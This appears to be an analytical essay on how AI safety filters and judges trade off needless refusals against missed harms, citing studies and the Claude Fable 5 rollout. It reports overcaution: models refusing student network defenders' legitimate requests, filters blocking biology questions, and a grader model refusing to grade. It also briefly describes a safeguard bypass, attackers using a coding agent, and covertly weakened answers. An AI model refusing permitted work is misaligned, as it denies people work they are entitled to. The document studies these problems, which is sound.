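pB > (1 − p)D, which means p > D / (B + D)

If B is 1 and D is 0.5, the claim has to be true only a third of the time. If D is 1,000, it has to be true more than 99.9% of the time. A typed sentence can hardly ever provide that much assurance, though verified identity might.

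Much useful context doesn't require trusting the user. An answer about stopping a Python program is harmless even if the user is lying about everything else. A judge can also read earlier messages and may have information about the product it is working in.

An admission of harmful intent deserves more weight than a reassuring claim, since people have little reason to falsely admit to it. This supports OpenAI's rule of refusing after such an admission. The rule gives limited protection because the same person can start a new conversation and leave the admission out.

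### A medical, a security and a fiction request

A user might say they are a nurse and ask how much of a common medicine is dangerous. Parents and carers may need this information as much as nurses do, and medicine leaflets already give safe limits. It is therefore reasonable to give those limits, the warning signs of an overdose and advice on getting emergency help, even if the user's claim is false. If the user showed signs of suicidal intent earlier in the conversation, the answer should change whether or not they are a nurse.

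In the security case, someone says they run a website and asks for help with a flaw in it. Explaining the flaw and how to fix it is useful whoever is asking. Code that exploits the flaw would work just as well against somebody else's site, so it matters a great deal whether the person really runs the site, and their word isn't enough.

Verifying users can greatly increase how much security work a model completes. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives vetted security professionals wider access. In tests of GPT-6 Astra, it raised the completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for code demonstrating that a flaw is exploitable, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for authorised attack simulations. OpenAI included these tasks to check whether its safeguards allow useful defensive work, so the low rates for ordinary users mean that the safeguards hinder legitimate researchers who haven't been vetted. EconoTimes' *OpenAI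 Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI said its stricter cybersecurity safeguards could constrain some security testing.

Suppose a novelist wants a scene in which one character threatens and then poisons another. The fictional setting makes the threat harmless, because nobody is threatening a real person. But a working recipe for the poison would still be dangerous, because a reader could copy it out of the novel. A model can write a menacing scene and leave the method vague. So a judge should give the fictional frame a lot of weight when the words would be harmful only if someone meant them, and little weight when the information itself is harmful.

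Even with this distinction, people can disagree about how much detail is too much. Whether an answer makes harm meaningfully easier depends on what is already easy to find and how skilled the reader is, and a judge can only estimate both. A novelist may also reasonably feel that a vague method spoils the scene.

Another question is who should have access to verification. OpenAI lets individuals apply to its cybersecurity programme, but its biology programme is for organisations. An independent biologist with a legitimate dual-use question therefore has no comparable way to prove that the question is legitimate.

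## What deployed systems show

People who defend computer networks often make requests that would look suspicious coming from a stranger. They ask how a piece of malware hides, or whether a known flaw affects their own server, and a model usually has only their word that they are defenders. Observing them at work can show whether overrefusal interferes with real tasks. But observers usually see only the system's final answer, not any judge's scores, so it is much harder to tell why the system refused.

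### Students defending a network

Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI (*Defensive Refusal Bias*, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Each conversation consists of one request and one reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024.

The paper reports 291 refusals, or 12.2% of requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The total includes deflections and vague guidance that avoids usable detail, as well as outright refusals. A shorter account on Scale's website, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), describes the full 12.2% as outright refusals.

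The models refused requests about system hardening (securing a system's configuration) most often, at 43.8%. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis.

The researchers identified refusals with software that searched for typical phrases. Three of them also checked 200 replies by hand and judged 35% to be refusals by majority vote, whereas the software had labelled 50% as refusals. The published agreement rate implies that about a third of the replies the software counted as refusals weren't refusals, and that about 5% of the remaining replies were refusals it missed. If those error rates held for the whole dataset, the two kinds of mistake would roughly cancel out, leaving the overall refusal rate at about 12%.

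Comparisons between kinds of request are more vulnerable to these mistakes. One of the phrases is a warning that something could be misused, which a model might add to a helpful answer about malware. Another is "I'm unable to", which a model might use because it has no access to the student's server. Such replies could have inflated the figure for system hardening.

### Attack-related words or risky tasks

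The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of 11 attack-related terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. The researchers call the other requests "semantically equivalent", but they didn't match the two groups by task. Students may have used these terms mainly when they wanted something riskier.

The task labels can't resolve this, because the researchers also assigned them by keyword. For example, the word "exploit" counts as an attack-related term and can also place a request under vulnerability assessment. A better test would be to change only the attack-related words in a request and check whether the model still refused. In their published rewriting instructions, the researchers instead told a language model to keep those words and remove statements of authorization.

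The words also can't explain most of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 118 requests contained any of the 11 terms, and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals, about 88% of the total, were for requests that contained none of the terms. System hardening had the highest refusal rate even though the phrases that define it, such as "lock down" and "security baseline", are not on the attack list.

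Campbell and colleagues tested how well different features predicted a refusal. They measured the chance that a classifier would rank a refused request above an answered one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attack-related terms and statements of authorization together scored 0.572, and task labels scored 0.569. Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, scored 0.827.

They conclude that the models react to how closely a request's meaning resembles harmful content, rather than to particular words. That is plausible, and it would be a subtler form of context-blindness. But embeddings also capture what the user is asking for, so they could predict well-founded refusals just as easily. The high score shows that the models treated similar requests similarly, but it doesn't show that they misunderstood the students' intentions.

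### Declaring a defensive purpose

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said that they were on the defending team or that the work was for the competition, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. When a request contained both such a statement and an attack-related term, the refusal rate was 50%, although that seems to represent only about five refusals out of ten requests.

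Students may have been more likely to explain themselves when they knew that a request sounded dangerous. To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the task, the researchers had a language model remove the explanation from refused requests while preserving the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but the fall amounts to only about ten requests. Language models' answers also vary between attempts, so some of the refused requests might have succeeded on a second attempt with the same wording. The paper reports no such retries, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to chance.

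A model may have reason to ignore a claim it can't check, but the claim justifies more refusals only if dishonest users make it more often than honest users do. Everyone in the competition had a legitimate purpose, so the extra caution only did harm, though a model reading one message couldn't have known that.

It isn't clear how much the refusals hurt the students' defence. The paper mentions comparing teams' refusal rates with their competition scores but reports no result. It also doesn't specify whether the refusals came from the models' training or from a separate filter, so they can't be traced to a faulty safety judge.

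### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed much more about the source of Claude Fable 5's refusals. When it released the model on June 9, 2026, separate classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that users received a notice.

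The filters were deliberately strict and diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic later acknowledged that the filters had affected people asking about symptoms, lab results and biology they were studying. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. It also averages over people who never discuss the restricted subjects. Suppose that biologists and security workers account for 50 of 1,000 sessions, and that the filters trigger in 40 of those and no others. The filters would then affect 4% of all sessions but 80% of the sessions from biologists and security workers.

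The diversion also made independent testing harder. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Most evaluators instead used Anthropic's programming interface, where a flagged prompt got a refusal unless they had set up another model to take over.

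### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Another safeguard, for work on building advanced AI models, gave no notice. Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made its answers less effective. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It expected that traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to its safety report, as quoted on a software blog (Willison, 2026). If those organisations used Fable 5 as much as others did, the safeguard could affect roughly 30% of their traffic. AI developers probably use it more than most, which would lower that share.

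Researchers strongly criticized the policy, and Anthropic reversed it within a day or so. In the Fortune article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported the company's apology. A spokesperson said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

A post for developers that Willison also quotes explains why making a filter visible could increase false alarms. People can probe a visible filter to learn what triggers it, so the company needs to make it more robust, while a hidden filter can target a narrower set of requests. Some false alarms might therefore come from anticipating attempts to get around a filter, even if the judge understands ordinary requests well.

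Hiding a safeguard also makes its mistakes harder to notice. A user who received a deliberately weakened answer might have assumed that the model was bad at the task, so a lack of complaints would have been weak evidence that the 0.03% estimate was right.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic then adjusted the filters several times, sometimes making them stricter and sometimes more permissive:

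| Date in 2026 | Change | Result that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| June 30 | New cybersecurity classifier | Blocks a newly found bypass in over 99% of cases, but flags more harmless coding and debugging |
| August 7 | New rules and training data for the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests diverted |
| September | Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |
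| November 9 | Fable 5.2 keeps strong filters, with wider access for vetted organisations | |

The June change followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic said the technique had produced only routine defensive work, which less capable models could also do. The filter had missed something it was supposed to block, but it's debatable whether that was harmful.

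Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* first describes the September figure as 60% fewer false positives, and later as around 60% fewer interventions of any kind. Part of the reduction came from allowing a type of work that the old rules had blocked, which a filter can do without getting any better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

At the same time, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction by choosing a wider safety margin. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company did so because the new model was more capable of cyberattacks, and that the filters were still more likely to trigger than those on another of its models, Opus 5. The 60% therefore combines the effects of new rules, a new margin and possibly a more accurate classifier, and outsiders can't separate them.

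Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same basic arrangement. Everyone can use Fable with its filters, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with looser restrictions. This helps legitimate specialists by identifying who they are, so it doesn't require more accurate filtering of their requests.

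### Harm that got through

Evidence of missed harms usually comes from investigations. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that suspected state-sponsored attackers had used its coding tool to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work. The company disrupted the campaign, but its safeguards had evidently not stopped the model from helping.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer way to find such cases. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. It states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation.

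Anthropic has used the method since June 2026, and the researchers report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is direct evidence of missed harms in a deployed system. The finding is consistent with the idea that a judge does better when it sees the whole conversation, but doesn't establish that idea. The other methods could have missed the misuse because its wording was mild, their rules were too narrow, or their threshold was too high.

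On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates are measured against another automated judge, so any harm that both missed doesn't count as a miss. At these rates, if 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, the method would catch about 780 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. That many false flags could be acceptable for choosing which conversations to review, but less so for blocking users.

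In mental health conversations, danger can emerge gradually, and the person at risk is often the user. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested three OpenAI models on 14 scripted conversations about emotional difficulties, and they ran each script five times per model. A clinical psychologist designed the scripts, each with ten user messages. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six aspects of safety, taking the earlier messages into account.

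In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis during the early disclosures. GPT-5-mini, a newer model, never scored below 7.8. Across all 14 conversations, the averages were much closer, at 8.41 for GPT-4o and 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, because most of the scripts contained no crisis. The models did not differ significantly on a combined safety score. An average can therefore hide a serious failure to recognise a crisis.

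The newer model recognised crises better without refusing more, but it was also more willing to give advice that might be better left to professionals. In a conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with GPT-4o's 9.68.

The tests accessed the models through OpenAI's API and did not involve real users or ChatGPT's filters. The user messages stayed the same whatever the model said, whereas a real teenager might have withdrawn or said more. The scores came from a language model, so a warning sign it missed would not have lowered them.

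Some evidence from real use emerges only after people have been hurt. Keeman and Keeman note that Character.ai, a service for talking to AI companions, banned users under 18 in October 2025 after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. Lawsuits can make private conversations public, but an allegation doesn't establish what caused a death, or whether a filter checked the conversation and misclassified it.

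### Why refusals are easier to see than misses

Users notice a needless refusal immediately and have a reason to complain, while those who deliberately seek a harmful answer have a reason to keep quiet when they get one. A person in distress may not recognise that an answer was harmful, and a third party harmed by it may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

This can badly distort how common each type of error appears to be. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless requests and lets through 1,000 harmful ones. If 5% of the blocked users complain and 0.1% of the misses become public, people will hear about 50 needless refusals and one miss. The filter will look far too strict, although it made both errors equally often.

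The missing cases could also affect how developers adjust their filters. Developers who respond mainly to complaints may loosen a filter that already misses too much. A single well-publicised bypass can lead them to tighten their filters instead, as the Amazon report did.

Developers can look at conversations that nobody reported, while outsiders have no comparable access. Even for developers, rare harms are hard to find by random sampling. If one in 10,000 of the conversations that pass a filter is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none. Automated monitoring can narrow the search, but it will tend to find the kinds of harm it recognises well. Anthropic keeps traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days in most cases, partly to find attacks that extend over many requests and to reduce false alarms.

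### Strict on purpose or blind to context

Screenshots of odd refusals are particularly hard to interpret. People post the most absurd ones, so they are poor evidence of how often such refusals happen. A screenshot may also leave out what triggered the filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory, attached files and search results. A harmless question about a spreadsheet could therefore trigger a filter because of another file in the conversation.

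Such a block would mean that the filter had enough context but failed to weigh it. In a screenshot, the block would look just like one triggered by a single word in the question.

A filter that blocks a school biology question may also be doing what its developer intended, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The new false alarms in ordinary coding after June 30 are better evidence that the filters are bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because the company wasn't trying to stop routine debugging. It may still have accepted those false alarms in exchange for a wider safety margin, though. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, described the filters as both imprecise and focused on avoiding missed harms, and both descriptions could well be true.

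Published error rates don't necessarily resolve the question either, because developers can define errors differently. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking a harmless question under a deliberately broad rule isn't an error, though the person asking still gets no answer from Fable. The August announcement, by contrast, applies the term false positive to the biology questions that Fable 5 blocked at launch.

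## How to check that a judge weighs the request

An outsider who receives a refusal can rarely tell whether the filter has a strict threshold or misclassified the request. Someone who can run the judge directly can find out more easily by testing it on cases where the right verdict is known. They first need to decide what the right verdicts are, and people's judgments depend on how much they know about the situation.

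### What people decide when they know the context

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 requests that look harmful on their own with two contexts, one meant to make answering safe and one meant to make it unsafe. It describes each context using contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research that considers who is sharing information with whom, and under what norms. Context had a statistically significant effect on people's safety judgments (p < 0.0001). Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, though the p-value doesn't show how large the effect was.

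About 21 people judged each case, far more than the handful that most safety datasets use. When opinion is divided, a small panel often misses the majority view. If 60% of people would call a case unsafe, most members of a three-person panel will agree only 65% of the time, compared with 83% for a panel of 21. So a judge that disagrees with a small panel may still agree with most people.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page shows how often seven language models from 2023 and 2024 matched the majority verdict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 89% and GPT-4o worst at 78%. It is tempting to conclude that all seven used the context, but that depends on how often the human verdict changed with it. A judge that ignores context must give the same verdict both times, so it gets one of the two wrong whenever the human verdict changes. If the verdict changes for a share f of the requests, the best such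 a judge can do is

1 − f/2

If f were 90%, the limit would be 55%, and all seven models would clearly be using the context. At 40%, the limit would be 80%, and GPT-4o's score would not show whether it uses the context. Anyone who publishes a test like this should also publish f.

Facts about the user can matter as much as the setting. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues collected health and financial advice from three chatbots for users with different levels of vulnerability. Evaluators who didn't know the user's circumstances rated the advice for highly vulnerable users 5 out of 7 for safety, while those who did rated the same advice 3.

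*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people react to refusals, seems at first to contradict this. In the study, 480 people played chatbot users. Each person read eight requests with an assigned motive, either benign or malicious, and rated the replies. For example, a request for classic jokes might come from a humorist writing a coffee-table book or from someone looking for material to offend people. The motive had almost no effect on the 3,840 ratings. Whether the reply matched the person's expectations mattered most, and people liked full answers best even when their assigned motive was malicious.

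The two studies measured different things. Someone pretending to want offensive jokes is pleased to get them, but their satisfaction is weak evidence that the answer was safe. Satisfaction ratings are useful for choosing how to decline. For example, partial answers, which gave general information without usable detail, drew less than half as much negative reaction as flat refusals. But a developer who used these ratings as harm labels would teach a judge to ignore motive.

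People also disagree most about the cases where context matters most. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from four students who scored the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 3. A single rater differed from the average of the other three by 0.27 points on clearly benign requests and by 0.56 on dual-use requests. A test should therefore include dual-use cases but report them separately, since a judge's "errors" there are partly disagreements between people.

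### Requests that differ in one respect

The early tests of overrefusal focused on vocabulary. XSTest (2023) has 250 safe requests that contain words associated with danger, and 200 unsafe ones so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. The researchers attributed the needless refusals they found to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. OR-Bench (2024) has many more requests, including the 1,319 difficult harmless ones that several of the training experiments used.

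Newer models mostly do well on these tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 requests from ten public collections and found the classic overrefusal tests close to saturated, so they no longer separate good models from better ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench* page also marks its test, which uses harmful requests, as saturated. A judge could still fail XSTest even if most chatbots pass it, but passing is now weak evidence that a system understands requests.

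OpenSafeIntent is harder because it keeps the task the same and changes the purpose. Each of its 115 sets has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them and later graded the responses of 20 models. A response's utility is its helpfulness, from 0 to 1, if it is safe, and 0 if it is unsafe. These are some of the results:

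| Model | Average utility, all three versions | Lower of benign and dual-use utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Average of 20 models | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Nobody should expect 1.00 in the first column, because a safe response to a malicious request can be only partly helpful. The second column excludes malicious requests but is still low. Unsafe answers seem to be the main reason, since models very rarely refused dual-use requests outright. When a model stayed safe on both the benign and dual-use versions of a request, its helpfulness was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version.

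Grouping the requests into sets also shows whether a model's failures are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across many, which average safety does not. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 60 of 300 requests, in 100 sets of three, so that its average safety is 80%. If all the failures fall in 20 sets, the model handles the other 80 tasks safely whatever the purpose. If they fall in 60 different sets, it does so for only 40. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 responded safely to every request in more sets. This measure needs to be reported alongside utility, because a model that refused everything would keep every set safe.

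The paraphrases test whether purpose or wording drives the behavior. On average, models answered all five wordings of a dual-use request safely in 53% of sets and unsafely in 21%. In another 25%, safety changed with the wording, although some of those changes may be normal variation between attempts.

The grader rated 58% of high-level answers to dual-use requests unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. This doesn't fit the assumption behind safe completion that general answers are safer than detailed ones. The grader rated only 19% of answers unsafe when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that. Models may have kept to generalities on the riskiest requests, which would make general answers look worse than they are. The grader was also least reliable on dual-use requests, where its harm scores were 0.78 points from the human average.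 On benign and malicious requests, it was about as close to that average as a human rater.

Developers can test a judge the same way, by keeping the request and the candidate replies fixed and changing only the stated motive. Zheng and colleagues did this with five reward models and GPT-4o with instructions. When a harmless-sounding request came with a malicious motive, most of the six judges switched from preferring full and partial answers to preferring refusals, which shows that they used the context. On requests that looked harmful, two of the reward models ranked the full answer first whatever the motive. Among the replies that held something back, partial answers often scored lowest, so training with these judges could discourage the kind of refusal that people minded least.

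### Changing the documents or the rules

*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) varies the documents that a system retrieves before it answers. Its test, RAGRefuse, has 2,970 cases in six areas, including medicine and law. Each request comes with three, five or seven passages, of which none, some or all are harmful. In one case, a user asks how clinicians evaluate chest pain, and the request comes with two ordinary medical passages and one about a forged medical certificate. The request is harmless, so a refusal counts as overrefusal.

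Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless requests and Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Refusals rose with the number of harmful passages. Going from three passages to seven, with the same pattern of harmful and harmless ones, increased the Llama model's refusals by 20–25%.

Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, though, because the instructions told the models to use only the information in the passages. If every passage was about something harmful, the models may have had nothing to answer the question with, and the grading could count a reply saying so as an indirect refusal. Replacing the harmful passages with harmless but irrelevant ones would separate the two explanations, since refusals would stay high if missing information caused them and fall if the harmful text did.

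A tester can also change the rules, which are part of the context. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges several safety policies for the same requests. One changed policy allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any sexual content, and another banned even neutral mentions of sensitive topics. On a set of requests in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new rules, but they changed about 5%.

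Ordinary accuracy did not reveal this problem. Removing the original policy changed accuracy by no more than about 0.02, so the judges had probably been applying standards from their own training. They followed the new rules better when safety wasn't mentioned. They changed their verdicts more than twice as often when the researchers labeled the same categories "1" and "2" instead of safe and unsafe.

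Judges did better with new facts than with new rules. The researchers wrote 194 requests using slang and events from after July 2024, which the judges were unlikely to know. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, while an explanation taken from a different request made no notable difference. This control shows that the judges responded to what the explanation said. A judge that used new facts well didn't necessarily follow new rules well, so a developer who needs both abilities has to test for both. Neither ability was associated with higher accuracy.

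### When the measurement ignores context

Many studies of overrefusal count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help". This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it has the same weakness as a judge that relies on refusal cues. It counts a harmful answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, and it can count a useful partial answer as a refusal because of one cautious sentence.

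Searching responses for a list of apologies also misses refusals in unfamiliar wording. The XSTest paper reports that one version of Llama 2 wouldn't say how to blow up a balloon, claiming that the question was not meaningful. The user gets no answer, but the search wouldn't find this refusal. Such lists also go out of date, since newer models apologize less when they refuse.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, measured how much this matters. Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 responses to unsafe requests according to whether the response gave substantial help. An apology or a warning at the start made no difference if help followed, and a cheerful opening didn't count as help if nothing useful came after it. They then compared automated methods with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

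κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Method | Kappa × 100 |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | 1.1 |
| Keyword matching | 37.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 39.0 |
| WildGuard | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 78.9 |
| Small language models trained on the human labels | 80.8–81.2 |

About 30% of the responses helped and 70% didn't. If a method also labels about 30% of responses as helping, it would agree with people about 58% of the time by chance. Under that assumption, keyword matching would agree with people about 73% of the time and GPT-4o about 91%. Keyword matching would therefore be only slightly better than labelling every response a refusal, which would be right 70% of the time.

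The better methods evaluate the request and the response together, because whether a response gives "substantial help" depends on what was requested. A response that only translates the request, for example, may contain many alarming words without helping anyone. The comparison is slightly unfair to the guard models because they were trained to label harm rather than compliance.

Language models can also fail as graders by refusing to grade. When Xie and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to reason before deciding, its kappa fell to −50.8 because it refused to give a verdict on material that contained an unsafe request. A tester who drops unanswered cases without reporting them will miss this overrefusal by the judge.

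Even a correct count of refusals may not show why a request went unanswered. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform that runs more than 40 safety and security tests, counts "I do not know" as a failure on overrefusal tests, although the model may not know the answer. *RefusalBench* (2026), which argues that refusal rates misrank leading models on biology requests, records a block by the service provider's filter as a refusal. This matches the user's experience, but it can't show whether the model or the filter was responsible.

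RefusalBench also includes 15 requests that models ought to refuse, as a reference point alongside the 141 in its main test. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* uses only harmful requests, 200 in total, to study how 16 models decline. This design suits that purpose, but it can't distinguish a model that refuses everything from one that refuses only what it should.

### A check in order

The first step is to cross harmless and harmful requests with several kinds of response. People who know the full context and the policy should label each combination. For most policies, the labels would look something like this:

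| Response | After a harmless request | After a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Harmless | Harmless |
| Harmless information in mild words | Harmless | Harmless |
| Harmless information in alarming words | Harmless | Harmless |
| Brief agreement, such as "I think so" | Harmless | Harmful |
| Usable dangerous instructions | Harmful | Harmful |
| The same instructions after an apology | Harmful | Harmful |

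The brief agreement is the only response whose label depends on the request. A judge that never looked at the request could get every other row right by reading the response carefully. Those rows are still worth testing because they show whether the judge reacts to alarming words or apologies. But a high score on a test made up mostly of those rows can't show that a judge weighs the request. The tester also needs plenty of responses whose harm depends on what came before, which are harder to write.

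The second step is to swap the requests for those responses and count how often the judge gets both versions right. A judge that ignores the request will never get both right, though it will get half of the individual verdicts right. A judge that guesses at random will get both right a quarter of the time. Counting only changed verdicts would be misleading, since a judge could change its verdict in the wrong direction. Paraphrased requests and dangerous instructions serve as controls, because their verdicts should stay the same. The response should still be on topic for the swapped request, so that the judge can't just react to irrelevance.

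Next, the tester adds refusal wording to harmful responses that the judge has already caught, and adds neutral sentences of similar length to copies of the same responses. The difference between the judge's failure rates on the two sets is the effect of the refusal wording. The tester also reports the share of harmful responses that the judge missed before any wording was added.

The results should then give the false alarms, missed harms and number of cases for every cell. Cells often have too few cases. If a judge is wrong on 40% of 100 cases, the 95% interval is roughly 30% to 50%. With 15 cases, it would be about 15% to 65%, which is too wide to compare two judges. Even a judge that makes no errors in 100 cases could have a true error rate of about 3%.

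### How a good score can hide both errors

This example uses invented numbers. A tester gives a judge 1,000 cases, half of them harmful:

| Type of case | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers with alarming words | 100 | 40 false alarms | 40% |
| Other harmless cases | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Harmful answers that contain an apology | 100 | 45 missed harms | 45% |
| Other harmful cases | 400 | 0 | 0% |
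| All cases | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% |

The judge does only slightly better than a coin toss on the two kinds of case that a context-blind judge would find hard, even though it is right 91.5% of the time overall. Reporting the two errors separately doesn't reveal the problem with apologies and alarming words, because the judge catches 91% of all harmful cases and passes 92% of harmless ones. Its F1 score of 0.91 doesn't reveal it either.

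The overall score also depends on how many cases of each type the tester included. If the same judge were used in a biology service where 40% of the traffic was harmless answers with alarming words and 1% was harmful answers with an apology, its accuracy would fall to about 84%. A developer who knew the judge's error rate for each type could predict this drop.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (June 2026) shows how far current practice is from this. The firm ran a range of guard models on 7,232 requests: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat, which contains real chatbot traffic, and 450 from XSTest. Its headline figure is the average F1 score on the three sets. It also publishes the share of unsafe requests that each guard caught and the share of safe ones it allowed, with a breakdown by set. NVIDIA, which makes several of the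 guards, partnered on the project, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

The XSTest results alone would reveal the first fault in the example, because all of XSTest's safe requests sound alarming. The headline figure, an average across three sets, would show it much less clearly. A guard that wrongly flagged 40% of the 250 safe requests but made no other mistakes would have an F1 score of 0.80 on XSTest. With perfect scores on the other two sets, its average would still be 0.93. Weighting the sets equally does make the problem more visible than pooling all the requests would, since those 100 false alarms are only 1.4% of the total.

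The second fault would not appear in these results. Artificial Analysis tested only requests and left the model's response empty, so the guards had no apologetic answers to misjudge. The benchmark included WildGuard, the guard that refusal wording fooled most often in Feng and colleagues' experiment, but used only its verdict on the request. Artificial Analysis acknowledges this limit, and lists longer conversations and policies supplied at runtime among the topics for future tests. Someone could reasonably use these results to choose a guard for screening requests, but would learn very little from them about which guard to use for checking responses or supplying a training reward.

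### Measuring the trained model

The last step is to train a policy model with the judge and measure both errors in that model, because a better score for the judge doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that scores responses against a written principle. They compared it with a Skywork reward model, chosen for its leading score on the safety part of a public benchmark, by training Qwen3-8B with each, using the same method and 2,000 requests.

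As a judge, the Skywork model scored higher on safety than RewardAnything, 96.0 to 90.2. But the policy trained with Skywork refused slightly more of XSTest's safe requests than the policy trained with RewardAnything. The RewardAnything policy also kept a high refusal rate on the unsafe requests. RewardAnything's principle explicitly called for fewer needless refusals, so the result doesn't show that it weighed requests better. It does show that the judge with the higher benchmark score can be the wrong choice.

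To find out whether the judge's use of the request matters, a developer could train a second policy with the same judge but shuffle the requests the judge receives. Training each policy several times would show how much the results vary by chance. A different judge should grade the policies, with people checking a sample.

The grader should use the same types of case as the test of the judge, to make errors traceable. If the policy refuses harmless requests of a kind that the judge scores correctly, the cause is probably the training method or the other rewards. If both fail on the same kind, the judge is more likely to be the cause.

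Some failures will occur even when the model understands what kind of response a request calls for. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use requests that each model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what sort of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often replied that the request called for a limited answer or a refusal. A more accurate judge might still help in such cases by penalizing the unsafe answers in training.
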